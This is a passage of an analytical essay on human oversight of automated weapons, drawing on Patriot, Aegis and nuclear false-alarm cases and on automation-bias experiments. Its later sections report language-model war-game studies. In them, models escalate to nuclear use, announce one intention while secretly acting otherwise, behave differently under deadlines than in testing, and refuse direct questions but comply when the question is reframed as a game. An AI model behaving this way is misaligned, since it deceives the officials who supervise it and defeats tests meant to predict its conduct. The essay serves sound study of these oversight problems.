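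Anduril has a point, because armed forces hold trials to discover faults before a war. Shutting down was also safer than carrying on without instructions, at least until another ship came near the boats. In all of these trials the people in charge learned of the failures, which counts against step 4. The Navy had a similar experience earlier with the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter. The aircraft first flew in 2013, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. It grounded the fleet for months after accidents in 2020, and decided in 2024 to give up the aircraft.

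### Errors that nobody records

Commanders' preference for reliable weapons works best against failures that their own side can see. A pilot notices when a drone crashes, and a captain notices when one rams his ship. But if a drone without a video link destroys a farmer's lorry ten kilometres behind enemy lines, the unit that launched it may learn only that the drone didn't come back.

Kokhanovskyy said that ten drones took off in his test, and the operators who inspected the area afterwards found two or so soldiers and a truck. That leaves about seven drones unaccounted for. They may have crashed harmlessly or found nothing to attack, but without a video link the operators could not have seen them make a mistake. The maker could truthfully report that he knew of no civilian casualties, but a minister would learn very little from that about whether there had been any.

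A unit can also underestimate its drones' error rate by inspecting only the strike sites that are easiest to reach. Suppose it launches 500 drones and inspects 100 of the strike sites, all close to the front, where it finds five wrong targets. It would report an error rate of 5%. If the other 400 drones flew over towns and chose the wrong target 20% of the time, the true rate would be 17%. Even if everyone in the chain of command were honest, the general would believe the error rate was less than a third of what it really was.

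Public evidence also has gaps because armies publish videos of successful strikes and rarely release footage of failures. Drone makers need investors and buyers, so they have reason to exaggerate what their software can do. Ukraine benefits when foreigners see Russian drones as indiscriminate, while Russia can blame a deliberate attack on a malfunction. Armies, governments and drone makers all keep performance figures secret, since an enemy who knew how the software fails could exploit it.

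Large errors are more likely to become public than small ones. The world learned about the Minab strike because it killed more than 175 people at a school. If targeting software led to the death of one man at home, his family might know that he was not a fighter, but the officers who approved the strike could record it as a success. UN monitors counted 372 civilian deaths in territory controlled by Kyiv in October 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Skuratov, but that figure doesn't separate deaths caused by autonomous drones from those caused by piloted drones or missiles.

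## Accidents and false alarms in earlier automated weapons

Armed forces investigate mistakes much more thoroughly when the victims are their own pilots. Inquiries into several accidents with older automated weapons have established what the crews saw, what the machines recorded and what senior officers had believed beforehand. These weapons followed rules that programmers wrote, so the accidents are an imperfect guide to software that learns from examples. But they provide some of the best evidence for steps 3 and 4, because investigators could compare beliefs about control with what happened.

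### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles, and guides interceptors to those it classifies as hostile. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier must approve each launch, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a soldier stops it.

John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the contractor adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an older system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are many more friendly and civilian aircraft to mistake for enemies. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

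The 1991 Gulf War changed the Army's view. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to direct each step of an interception, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. During the war, President George H. W. Bush announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds. Congress's auditors later found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. The others may also have succeeded, but the president was far more certain than the evidence allowed. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on automatic mode, but he failed to persuade officials. The Army then cut crews' training and put less experienced soldiers in charge of the system.

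Early on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

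The Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, lists eight groups of contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning its crew. The Patriot's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on models from around the world instead of those Iraq was thought to have, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The US Army had also trained them to fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

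Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook it for an enemy system and fired a missile at it. No one died. Commanders had meanwhile put the Patriot launchers on standby to try to review each launch beforehand. The Patriots stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, interference between radars made a false ballistic missile appear on the crews' screens. The officer directing the battalion's batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The commanders had added this human decision to the process, but the officer meant only that the batteries should prepare to fire. He didn't know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire at once. The interceptor searched for a missile that didn't exist, found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

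White had named Patriots among his main worries in his last e-mail home, according to UPI (2003). Other pilots shared his concern, having noticed how often Patriot radars locked on to them. Army testers had found that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had not corrected the fault or told crews about it in training. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that IFF had performed badly in many exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. This is strong evidence for step 4, in which leaders do not learn of a gap in their control, because the information existed but had not changed what the people in charge believed or did.

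The overall figures could also have reassured them. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. But Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 targets (18%) were friendly. If they had engaged 900 enemy missiles and made the same two mistakes, about 0.2% of their targets would have been friendly. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the crews' trust in automation suited a heavy missile attack, whereas this war had about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

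After White's death the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order largely ended Patriot's role in the war. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews met situations they hadn't trained for.

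### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system designed to track many aircraft and missiles at once and help the crew fire at them quickly. The airliner was climbing along a normal civilian route, but the crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending to attack. They decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar.

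Aegis had the correct altitude. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, which the Department of Defense released that August, mainly blamed human error under stress. A later reconstruction helps to explain the crew's mistake. *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner as track 4474, while a nearby ship, USS *Sides*, was following it as 4131. The computer matched the two tracks, kept the number 4131 for the airliner, and gave 4474 to a distant American jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* describes the report as true, "but for the wrong aircraft". Someone may instead have misread the shrinking distance to the airliner as a shrinking altitude.

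The captain of *Sides* had concluded that the contact was an airliner, but he kept this to himself because he assumed that Aegis gave *Vincennes* a better picture than his own. This was automation bias toward a system he wasn't using, and it meant that *Vincennes* didn't get an independent warning.

Senior leaders were also mistaken. Admiral William Crowe, the top U.S. military officer, first told the public that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The inquiry corrected Crowe's account in less than seven weeks, partly because Aegis had recorded its own data. Without those recordings, the crew's false memory of a diving aircraft might have become the official account.

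### A similar mistake in 2024

Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two airmen ejected safely, and the other passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet.

The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed. They also had what investigators called an "expectation and false belief" that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the data link between ships and aircraft were working. Both had failed repeatedly for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the link had been down for about three hours that evening. After the first report that the ship was shooting at friendly jets, almost five minutes passed without the responsible officer ordering a ceasefire. Vice Admiral George Wikoff,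 the fleet commander, wrote, "I failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated".

People also shoot down friendly aircraft without an automated air-defence system. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026, though Kuwaiti ground defences were suspected at first. On 4 December an American aircraft brought down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz through "incorrect targeting", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026). An accident with an automated weapon therefore doesn't prove that people alone would have done better.

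### Nuclear alarms that people stopped

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet launch. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and found that none had detected any missiles. Within about six minutes, they concluded that the alarm was false.

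Data from an exercise tape simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system. NORAD had evidently believed that its testing was separate enough from its real work, and it afterwards moved the testing to another site. But two more false alarms occurred the following June. NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip replaced some zeros with twos, which turned the test messages into false warnings, and officers again had to work out that nobody was attacking.

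Paul Scharre opens *Army of None* (2018) with a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union's new Oko satellites were designed to detect the flames of American missiles. Just after midnight, the system reported one launch, then four more. Tensions were high because the Soviet military had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a malfunction. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and had faults. Ground radars later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missiles. Petrov later said that his commanders had rushed the system into service, which supports step 1. The common claim that he prevented a war is less certain, because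 his superiors would also have looked for radar confirmation and the decision to launch wasn't his.

These cases count against the strongest form of step 3, because supervisors did catch the errors that mattered most. They had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked:

| Case | Time available | Independent evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About one minute | Little, because equipment was missing | Crew fired |
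| *Vincennes*, 1988 | About four minutes | A nearby captain disagreed but said nothing | Crew fired |
| NORAD, 1979 | About six minutes | Radar and satellite stations saw no missiles | Officers dismissed the alarm |
| Oko, 1983 | A few minutes | Petrov's reasoning, then radar | Petrov reported a malfunction |

The crew of *Vincennes* had nearly as long as the officers at NORAD, so time alone doesn't explain the difference. The NORAD officers could check the 1979 warning against separate sensors, and Petrov had a specific reason to distrust his. The comparison is also biased, because a nuclear false alarm that people failed to stop might have left no historians to study it.

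### Launch locks and the Perimeter system

Nuclear planners want weapons that always work when a leader orders their use and never work otherwise, but measures that help with one aim often hurt the other. Suppose two officers each have a 5% chance of failing to carry out a genuine order and a 1% chance of trying to launch without one. If a launch needs both officers, and their errors are independent, the chance of an unauthorised launch is 0.01%, but a genuine order fails almost 10% of the time. If either officer can launch alone, a genuine order fails 0.25% of the time, but the chance of an unauthorised launch rises to about 2%.

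Rivalry favours "always", because Moscow would have had more reason to strike first if it had thought that killing the president or cutting a cable could prevent American retaliation. Yet the United States also strengthened "never" during the Cold War. In 1960 members of Congress visited NATO bases in Europe where American nuclear bombs hung on allied aircraft. The law required American custody of the bombs, but at one base this meant a single young sentry with a rifle. The visitors' alarm helped persuade President Kennedy in 1962 to order coded locks, known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. This counts against step 1, because a government in an intense arms race discovered a gap in its control and acted to close it.

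American missile submarines went without the locks until the 1990s, because a crew cut off from Washington might have been unable to retaliate. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force kept the unlocking code for its land-based Minuteman missiles at eight zeros so that the code couldn't delay a launch. Robert McNamara, who had pressed for the locks as defence secretary, told Blair decades later that he had never known about the code. The Air Force has denied that it used such a code. If Blair was right, McNamara misjudged his control over the missiles, because he believed in a safeguard that his own officers had made useless.

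The Soviet Union feared that an American strike would kill its leaders before they could respond, so it built Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. If triggered, Perimeter would send rockets across the country to broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ on how much of the Soviet Perimeter system was automatic. The best-known description comes largely from Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it. In his account, leaders had to switch the system on in a crisis. It then checked whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and whether contact with the high command had failed. If both were true, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker, who made the final decision. Other former officials told American interviewers in the 1990s that engineers had also designed a version without those officers, but they disagreed about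 whether it had entered service. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. In that respect, delegating the later decision gave the leader more control over the immediate one. But the bunker crew would have had to make that later decision in terrible conditions, with almost no information. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so it couldn't deter an American government that didn't know about it.

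### Whether such accidents are inevitable

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will inevitably fail because they are both complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description well. Radar interference, launchers on standby, an ambiguous order, the automatic mode and an interceptor with its own seeker combined to kill a pilot, although none would have done so alone.

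Perrow also identified a conflict in how to manage such systems. Fast-moving failures call for central authority and strict procedures, but unfamiliar ones call for people on the spot who can improvise, and an organisation can't fully have both.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. They studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and dangerous but have few serious accidents. They attributed this safety record to constant training, backup systems, a habit of learning from small mistakes, and letting the most expert person take charge in an emergency. Hawley accepts that such "high-reliability organisations" exist but says that Patriot units have never been among them, partly because the Army moves soldiers to other jobs before they become expert.

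Patriot crews also get much less practice with real events than carrier crews, who land aircraft every day at sea and quickly see their mistakes. One general told Hawley's laboratory that a Patriot crew's work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Most Patriot crews never fire at a real target, so they have little chance to learn when the system is wrong. In peacetime, the crews of most autonomous weapons will get an amount of real practice closer to a Patriot crew's than to a carrier crew's.

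The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose a case that should have favoured the optimists, since the armed forces had spent heavily on safety and never had an accidental nuclear war. But he found many near misses that outsiders hadn't known about, some caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed fighters, until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, a radar station reported a missile from Cuba because operators were running a test tape just as a satellite appeared. Test data also led to NORAD's false alarm seventeen years later.

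Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. Supporters of the other view can reply that someone stopped every near miss from becoming a disaster, as a reliable organisation should. The record is too short to settle the argument. If the radar alarm of 1962, the three at NORAD and the one in 1983 each carried the same independent chance *p* of causing a war, the chance of surviving all five was (1 − *p*)⁵. This chance falls below 5% only when *p* exceeds about 45%, so the five escapes could reflect either a very safe system or extreme luck.

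### Faults that began in procurement

Both theories concentrate on what happens after a weapon enters service. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that many accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide how the software will work. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software in a fixed sequence of written requirements, design, coding and testing. The soldiers who will use it give most of their feedback near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90% of decisions that affect safety are made in the initial concept stage.

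In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the main contractor for Aegis, wanted the system's display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe, who had served on warships in Vietnam, lost the argument, so operators on *Vincennes* had to compare altitudes from different moments during a battle. Fogarty's 153-page report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA. The Navy's tests hadn't prepared crews well either, because crews could guess from the layout of the range where and when a threat would appear.

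Ding also discusses a Patriot battery that failed to stop a Scud from killing 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The software counted time in tenths of a second, which a computer can't store exactly in binary, so each count was off by about a ten-millionth of a second. After the system had run continuously for 100 hours, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked in the wrong place. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect anyone to run the system for so long. Perrow's theory explains this failure poorly, since the fault was simple and the specialists understood it.

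For contrast, Ding describes software that the US Air Force used to schedule the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers worked closely with its users, and when the number of flights overwhelmed it, they fixed the problem within 12 hours. One 17-day operation is thin evidence, as Ding acknowledges, and a scheduling error is easier to recover from than a mistaken missile launch. Frequent updates also create new faults, so Ding doubts that this approach suits nuclear command. His theory works best as an addition to the other two, because better procurement might have given *Vincennes* a clearer display but wouldn't have made the captain of *Sides* speak up.

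### Whether competition caused the failures

The Cold War shaped most of these systems. Patriot's automatic mode came from a defence against Soviet nuclear missiles, and the Navy built Aegis to survive mass Soviet attacks at sea. Both were designed for battles with many enemies and little time, so rivalry contributed to step 2 by giving engineers good reason to move decisions to machines. The fatal accidents happened when commanders used these systems in a different kind of war, in crowded skies with few enemies or none.

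The evidence for step 1 is weaker. The Army shortened Patriot training and ignored Hawley's warning in the 1990s, after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no comparable military rival. Pride in the 1991 campaign and ordinary personnel policy explain this better than fear of falling behind. *Gettysburg* had been in the Red Sea for only a few days and was fighting the Houthis, who were not competing with the US Navy to automate air defence. Oko is the best example of a race lowering standards, because Soviet commanders hurried an unreliable system into service to get earlier warning of American missiles.

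Competition probably did the most to make such errors dangerous. A test tape in the wrong computer would have been a nuisance in peaceful times, but it was dangerous in 1979 because two hostile countries kept missiles ready to launch within minutes, as the armies of 1914 had kept their mobilisation plans ready.

### From fixed rules to learned systems

Ding considers old military software a good foundation for understanding AI, because AI weapons are software too, and their makers use many of the same contractors and procedures. At least the lesson about human operators probably applies to AI weapons. A crew that has one minute to decide, has no second source of information and is trained to trust the screen will struggle to catch an error, whatever kind of program made it.

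The cause of a mistake may be harder to find when a weapon uses a neural network. British investigators could read the Patriot's description of an anti-radiation missile, see that the Tornado matched it, and recommend a narrower one. A neural network contains no such description and instead classifies images using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers are developing methods to interpret these networks, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that none yet provides conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

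Learned systems could also avoid some of the old mistakes. A network trained on thousands of real flights might recognise a jet preparing to land even when its IFF had failed, which the Patriot's rules could not do. But that would depend on how many flights with failed IFF were in its training data, and such failures are rare.

Hawley's main advice is for crews to build trust in a system gradually, learning from experience when it is right and when it needs checking. Patriot's software changed slowly enough for crews to do this, though the Army rarely kept them in the job long enough. If the Pentagon meets its current target of fielding new AI models within 30 days of their release, crews may have to relearn a system's weaknesses with each new model.

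## Experiments and war games on human supervision

Accident inquiries can explain why one crew fired at the wrong aircraft, but they can't show how often other trained people would make the same mistake. To measure that, researchers give many people the same task, control whether the machine's advice is right, and count how often people follow it. These experiments are the most direct test of step 3, in which supervisors catch fewer errors than planners assume.

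### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, tried to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants saw pictures and were told which wing and tail shapes to look for. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant classified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds the participant then received a recommendation and could change the answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether its advice was correct.

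People's background in AI affected how much they relied on it. Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If individuals change in the same way as they learn, a short course on AI could make an officer rely on it more, and only longer experience would make her rely on it less. But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through training.

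Changing an answer to follow the AI's advice isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. People who are more or less guessing have good reason to take advice from a well-tested program. The survey therefore measured reliance on AI, which is automation bias only when people have reason to doubt the advice.

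*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) came closer to measuring automation bias. In May 2025, the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When that advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

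The cadets also responded more to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but in only 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). The cadets' response makes sense only if the description is true. If a contractor exaggerates how well it has tested a system, even well-trained officers may trust the system too much.

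This is evidence against a strong version of step 3, since trained people mostly resisted bad advice. However, the design probably made resistance easier. Participants made their own judgment before seeing the advice, whereas an officer using targeting software often sees its proposal first. They also made only ten decisions, no lives were at stake, and they received only a little course credit for taking part. The researchers couldn't test whether people would notice a threat that the machine had failed to report.

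Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, which would make distrust of machines far more common than automation bias. That figure probably overstates distrust. It appears to be a share of all easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of them. If so, participants kept their first answer in about nine out of ten rounds with correct advice, and many presumably did so because it was already right.

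The cadets' opinions are better evidence of distrust. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is generally more accurate than people, while civilians clearly tended to agree. Kahn and colleagues also cite the *Vincennes*, whose crew they think rejected correct information from the ship's computer. But the confusion over track numbers suggests that the crew may have misunderstood the computer rather than distrusted it.

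It is unclear whether experience will reduce automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that it may decline as people learn more about AI, which fits the nine-country survey. But David Lyell and Enrico Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software would make fewer errors, but an officer who has seen it be right a thousand times has little reason to check it again, so she might catch a smaller share of them.

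### An overloaded reviewer

Small changes in attention matter a great deal when a reviewer handles many proposals. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors when alert would let 5 through. If she catches only 30% when overloaded, she would let 35 through. These numbers are illustrative.

A minister who had seen only the alert reviewer's results would expect 5 wrong strikes, but an overloaded human reviewer would approve 35. Halving the software's errors would still leave about 18. Adding a second overloaded reviewer would reduce the original 35 to about 25 if the two made independent mistakes, but the reduction would be much smaller if both were looking at the same misleading screen. The minister would also need to know how many correct proposals the reviewers rejected, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch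 every error but also block every correct proposal.

Few studies compare the number of errors reviewers catch with the number their commanders expect them to catch, and neither aircraft experiment did. Review times in real campaigns are a poor substitute for this comparison. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of reviews lasting only seconds in Gaza were probably wrong, and that the targeting there reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept.

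An army could fairly cheaply compare commanders' estimates of how many errors reviewers catch with the number they actually catch by planting errors during an exercise at wartime speed. It would have to ask commanders for their estimates beforehand and keep the reviewers from learning the day of the test, since people who expect planted errors look harder for them.

### War games with human players

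War games put people in charge of whole forces, so they can show whether players choose to give up control. RAND ran one about automated forces and published the results in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant regional power, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. To signal resolve during the conflict, players changed how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of the machines then led to unintended escalation.

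The study's lead author, Yuna Wong, described the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). Her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anybody caring. Instead, the simulated fighting killed people, which sharply raised the tension. She said the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage".

Leaders can signal resolve by giving machines more autonomy, because this makes a last-minute reversal less likely. They give up some control on purpose, but they misjudge their control if they think they can take it back in time. The players in RAND's war game seem to have made something like that mistake. But this was one exploratory game, and its designers had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave. The game is therefore better evidence that people will give up control for an advantage than that real machines would escalate.

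RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals rivals send each other, especially attempts to calm a crisis. If a country pulls back two ships as a gesture, software may treat the move only as an improvement in its own side's odds, even where an admiral may recognise the intent. People supervising from a distance may miss it too. Breaking Defense (2024) described a Hoover Institution game in which the United States and China both sent large uncrewed forces to the South China Sea. Remote operators of such forces can perceive very little of what is happening around the vehicles, even when the link works.

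*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used a game to test whether information about a weapon's reliability affects the advice leaders get. In the game, 48 teams made up of 214 national security experts advised an American president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. Each team had to recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers told some teams the weapon was very accurate and others that it was less accurate, and also varied how well its crew had trained. Neither the weapon's stated accuracy nor its crew's training had a statistically detectable effect on what the experts chose. In the next round, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

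If experts ignore this information, even an honest test report may not improve their decisions. But the game was too small to rule out moderate effects. The comparison had about 24 teams on each side. If half of them would normally make a given choice, that share would have to rise or fall by about 28 percentage points before researchers could tell the change from chance.

### War games played by language models

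Officers who supervise planning software also need to know what language models tend to recommend. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulate whole teams in their war game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4o matched them on only 9. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

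In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models run imaginary countries. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and escalation occasionally led to nuclear strikes. According to a brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one not trained on human feedback, which developers use to make models follow instructions.

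Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested newer models in 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and neither side ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions. After one side took a nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

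GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It was restrained in its four open-ended games against the other models and lost them all, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. An official who had tested it only without time pressure would have badly misjudged how it would behave in a crisis. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't be sure that time pressure alone caused the change.

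Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one and the opponent could not know that it was unintended. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars began this way, while Gemini chose its only one deliberately. Payne set the frequency of accidents himself, so it is not evidence about real command systems. But the game illustrates how an adversary can mistake a loss of control for a decision.

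Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, doubt that such escalation comes from the models themselves. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they describe a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the AI players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

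League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which might explain the early restraint. They add that repetition alone wouldn't reveal a biased model, because the same bias would affect every run. Their result is only partly reassuring, because a government that used AI in a real crisis would probably give it a goal.

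*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests single decisions rather than a full game. It contains 151 nuclear policy scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied which country was in charge and asked eight American and Chinese models each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

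Those figures are far lower than Payne's 95% partly because they are shares of individual answers, while his is a share of whole games. His games averaged about 30 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one nuclear strike. Differences in scenarios, options and models may explain the remaining gap between 45% and 95%.

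The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found may matter more to a supervisor than the averages. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice. Asking several times could reveal this, but consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

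The wording and setting of a prompt also affect what models recommend. Jensen and colleagues' models chose a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies. A change caused by language alone is harder to defend. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis history and changed only the language of the prompt. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Several models also refused to answer when asked directly about launching nuclear weapons, but would make the same decision when it was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in testing is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do inside planning software that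 words the question differently.

AI players have not always been more aggressive than people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a simulated Taiwan Strait crisis in which the human team threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. The AI's advice was more defensive and aimed at limiting confrontation. None of these studies can show how an official would respond to such advice in a real war. Most don't include a human supervisor, so they are better evidence about whether leaders can predict a model's behavior than about whether anyone would stop it.

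### When two automated forces meet

Two automated forces can drive up each other's numbers, as the two booksellers' pricing programs drove up each other's prices on Amazon. Suppose country A's software keeps 20% more drones near a disputed border than it detects on the other side, while country B's software matches A's number. If B starts with 20 drones, A sends 24, B matches them, A raises its number to 29, and so on. If each round takes 30 seconds, both sides have more than 120 drones at the border after ten rounds, or five minutes.

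More generally, if A sends *a* drones for every one of B's, and B sends *b* for every one of A's, both numbers keep growing if *a* × *b* is greater than 1. A's engineers know that *a* is 1.2, so their system is stable only if *b* is no more than about 0.83. But B keeps *b* secret and could change it with a software update. If A's engineers tested their system against a fixed group of 20 drones, it would send 24 and stop, and they might reasonably report that it was under control.

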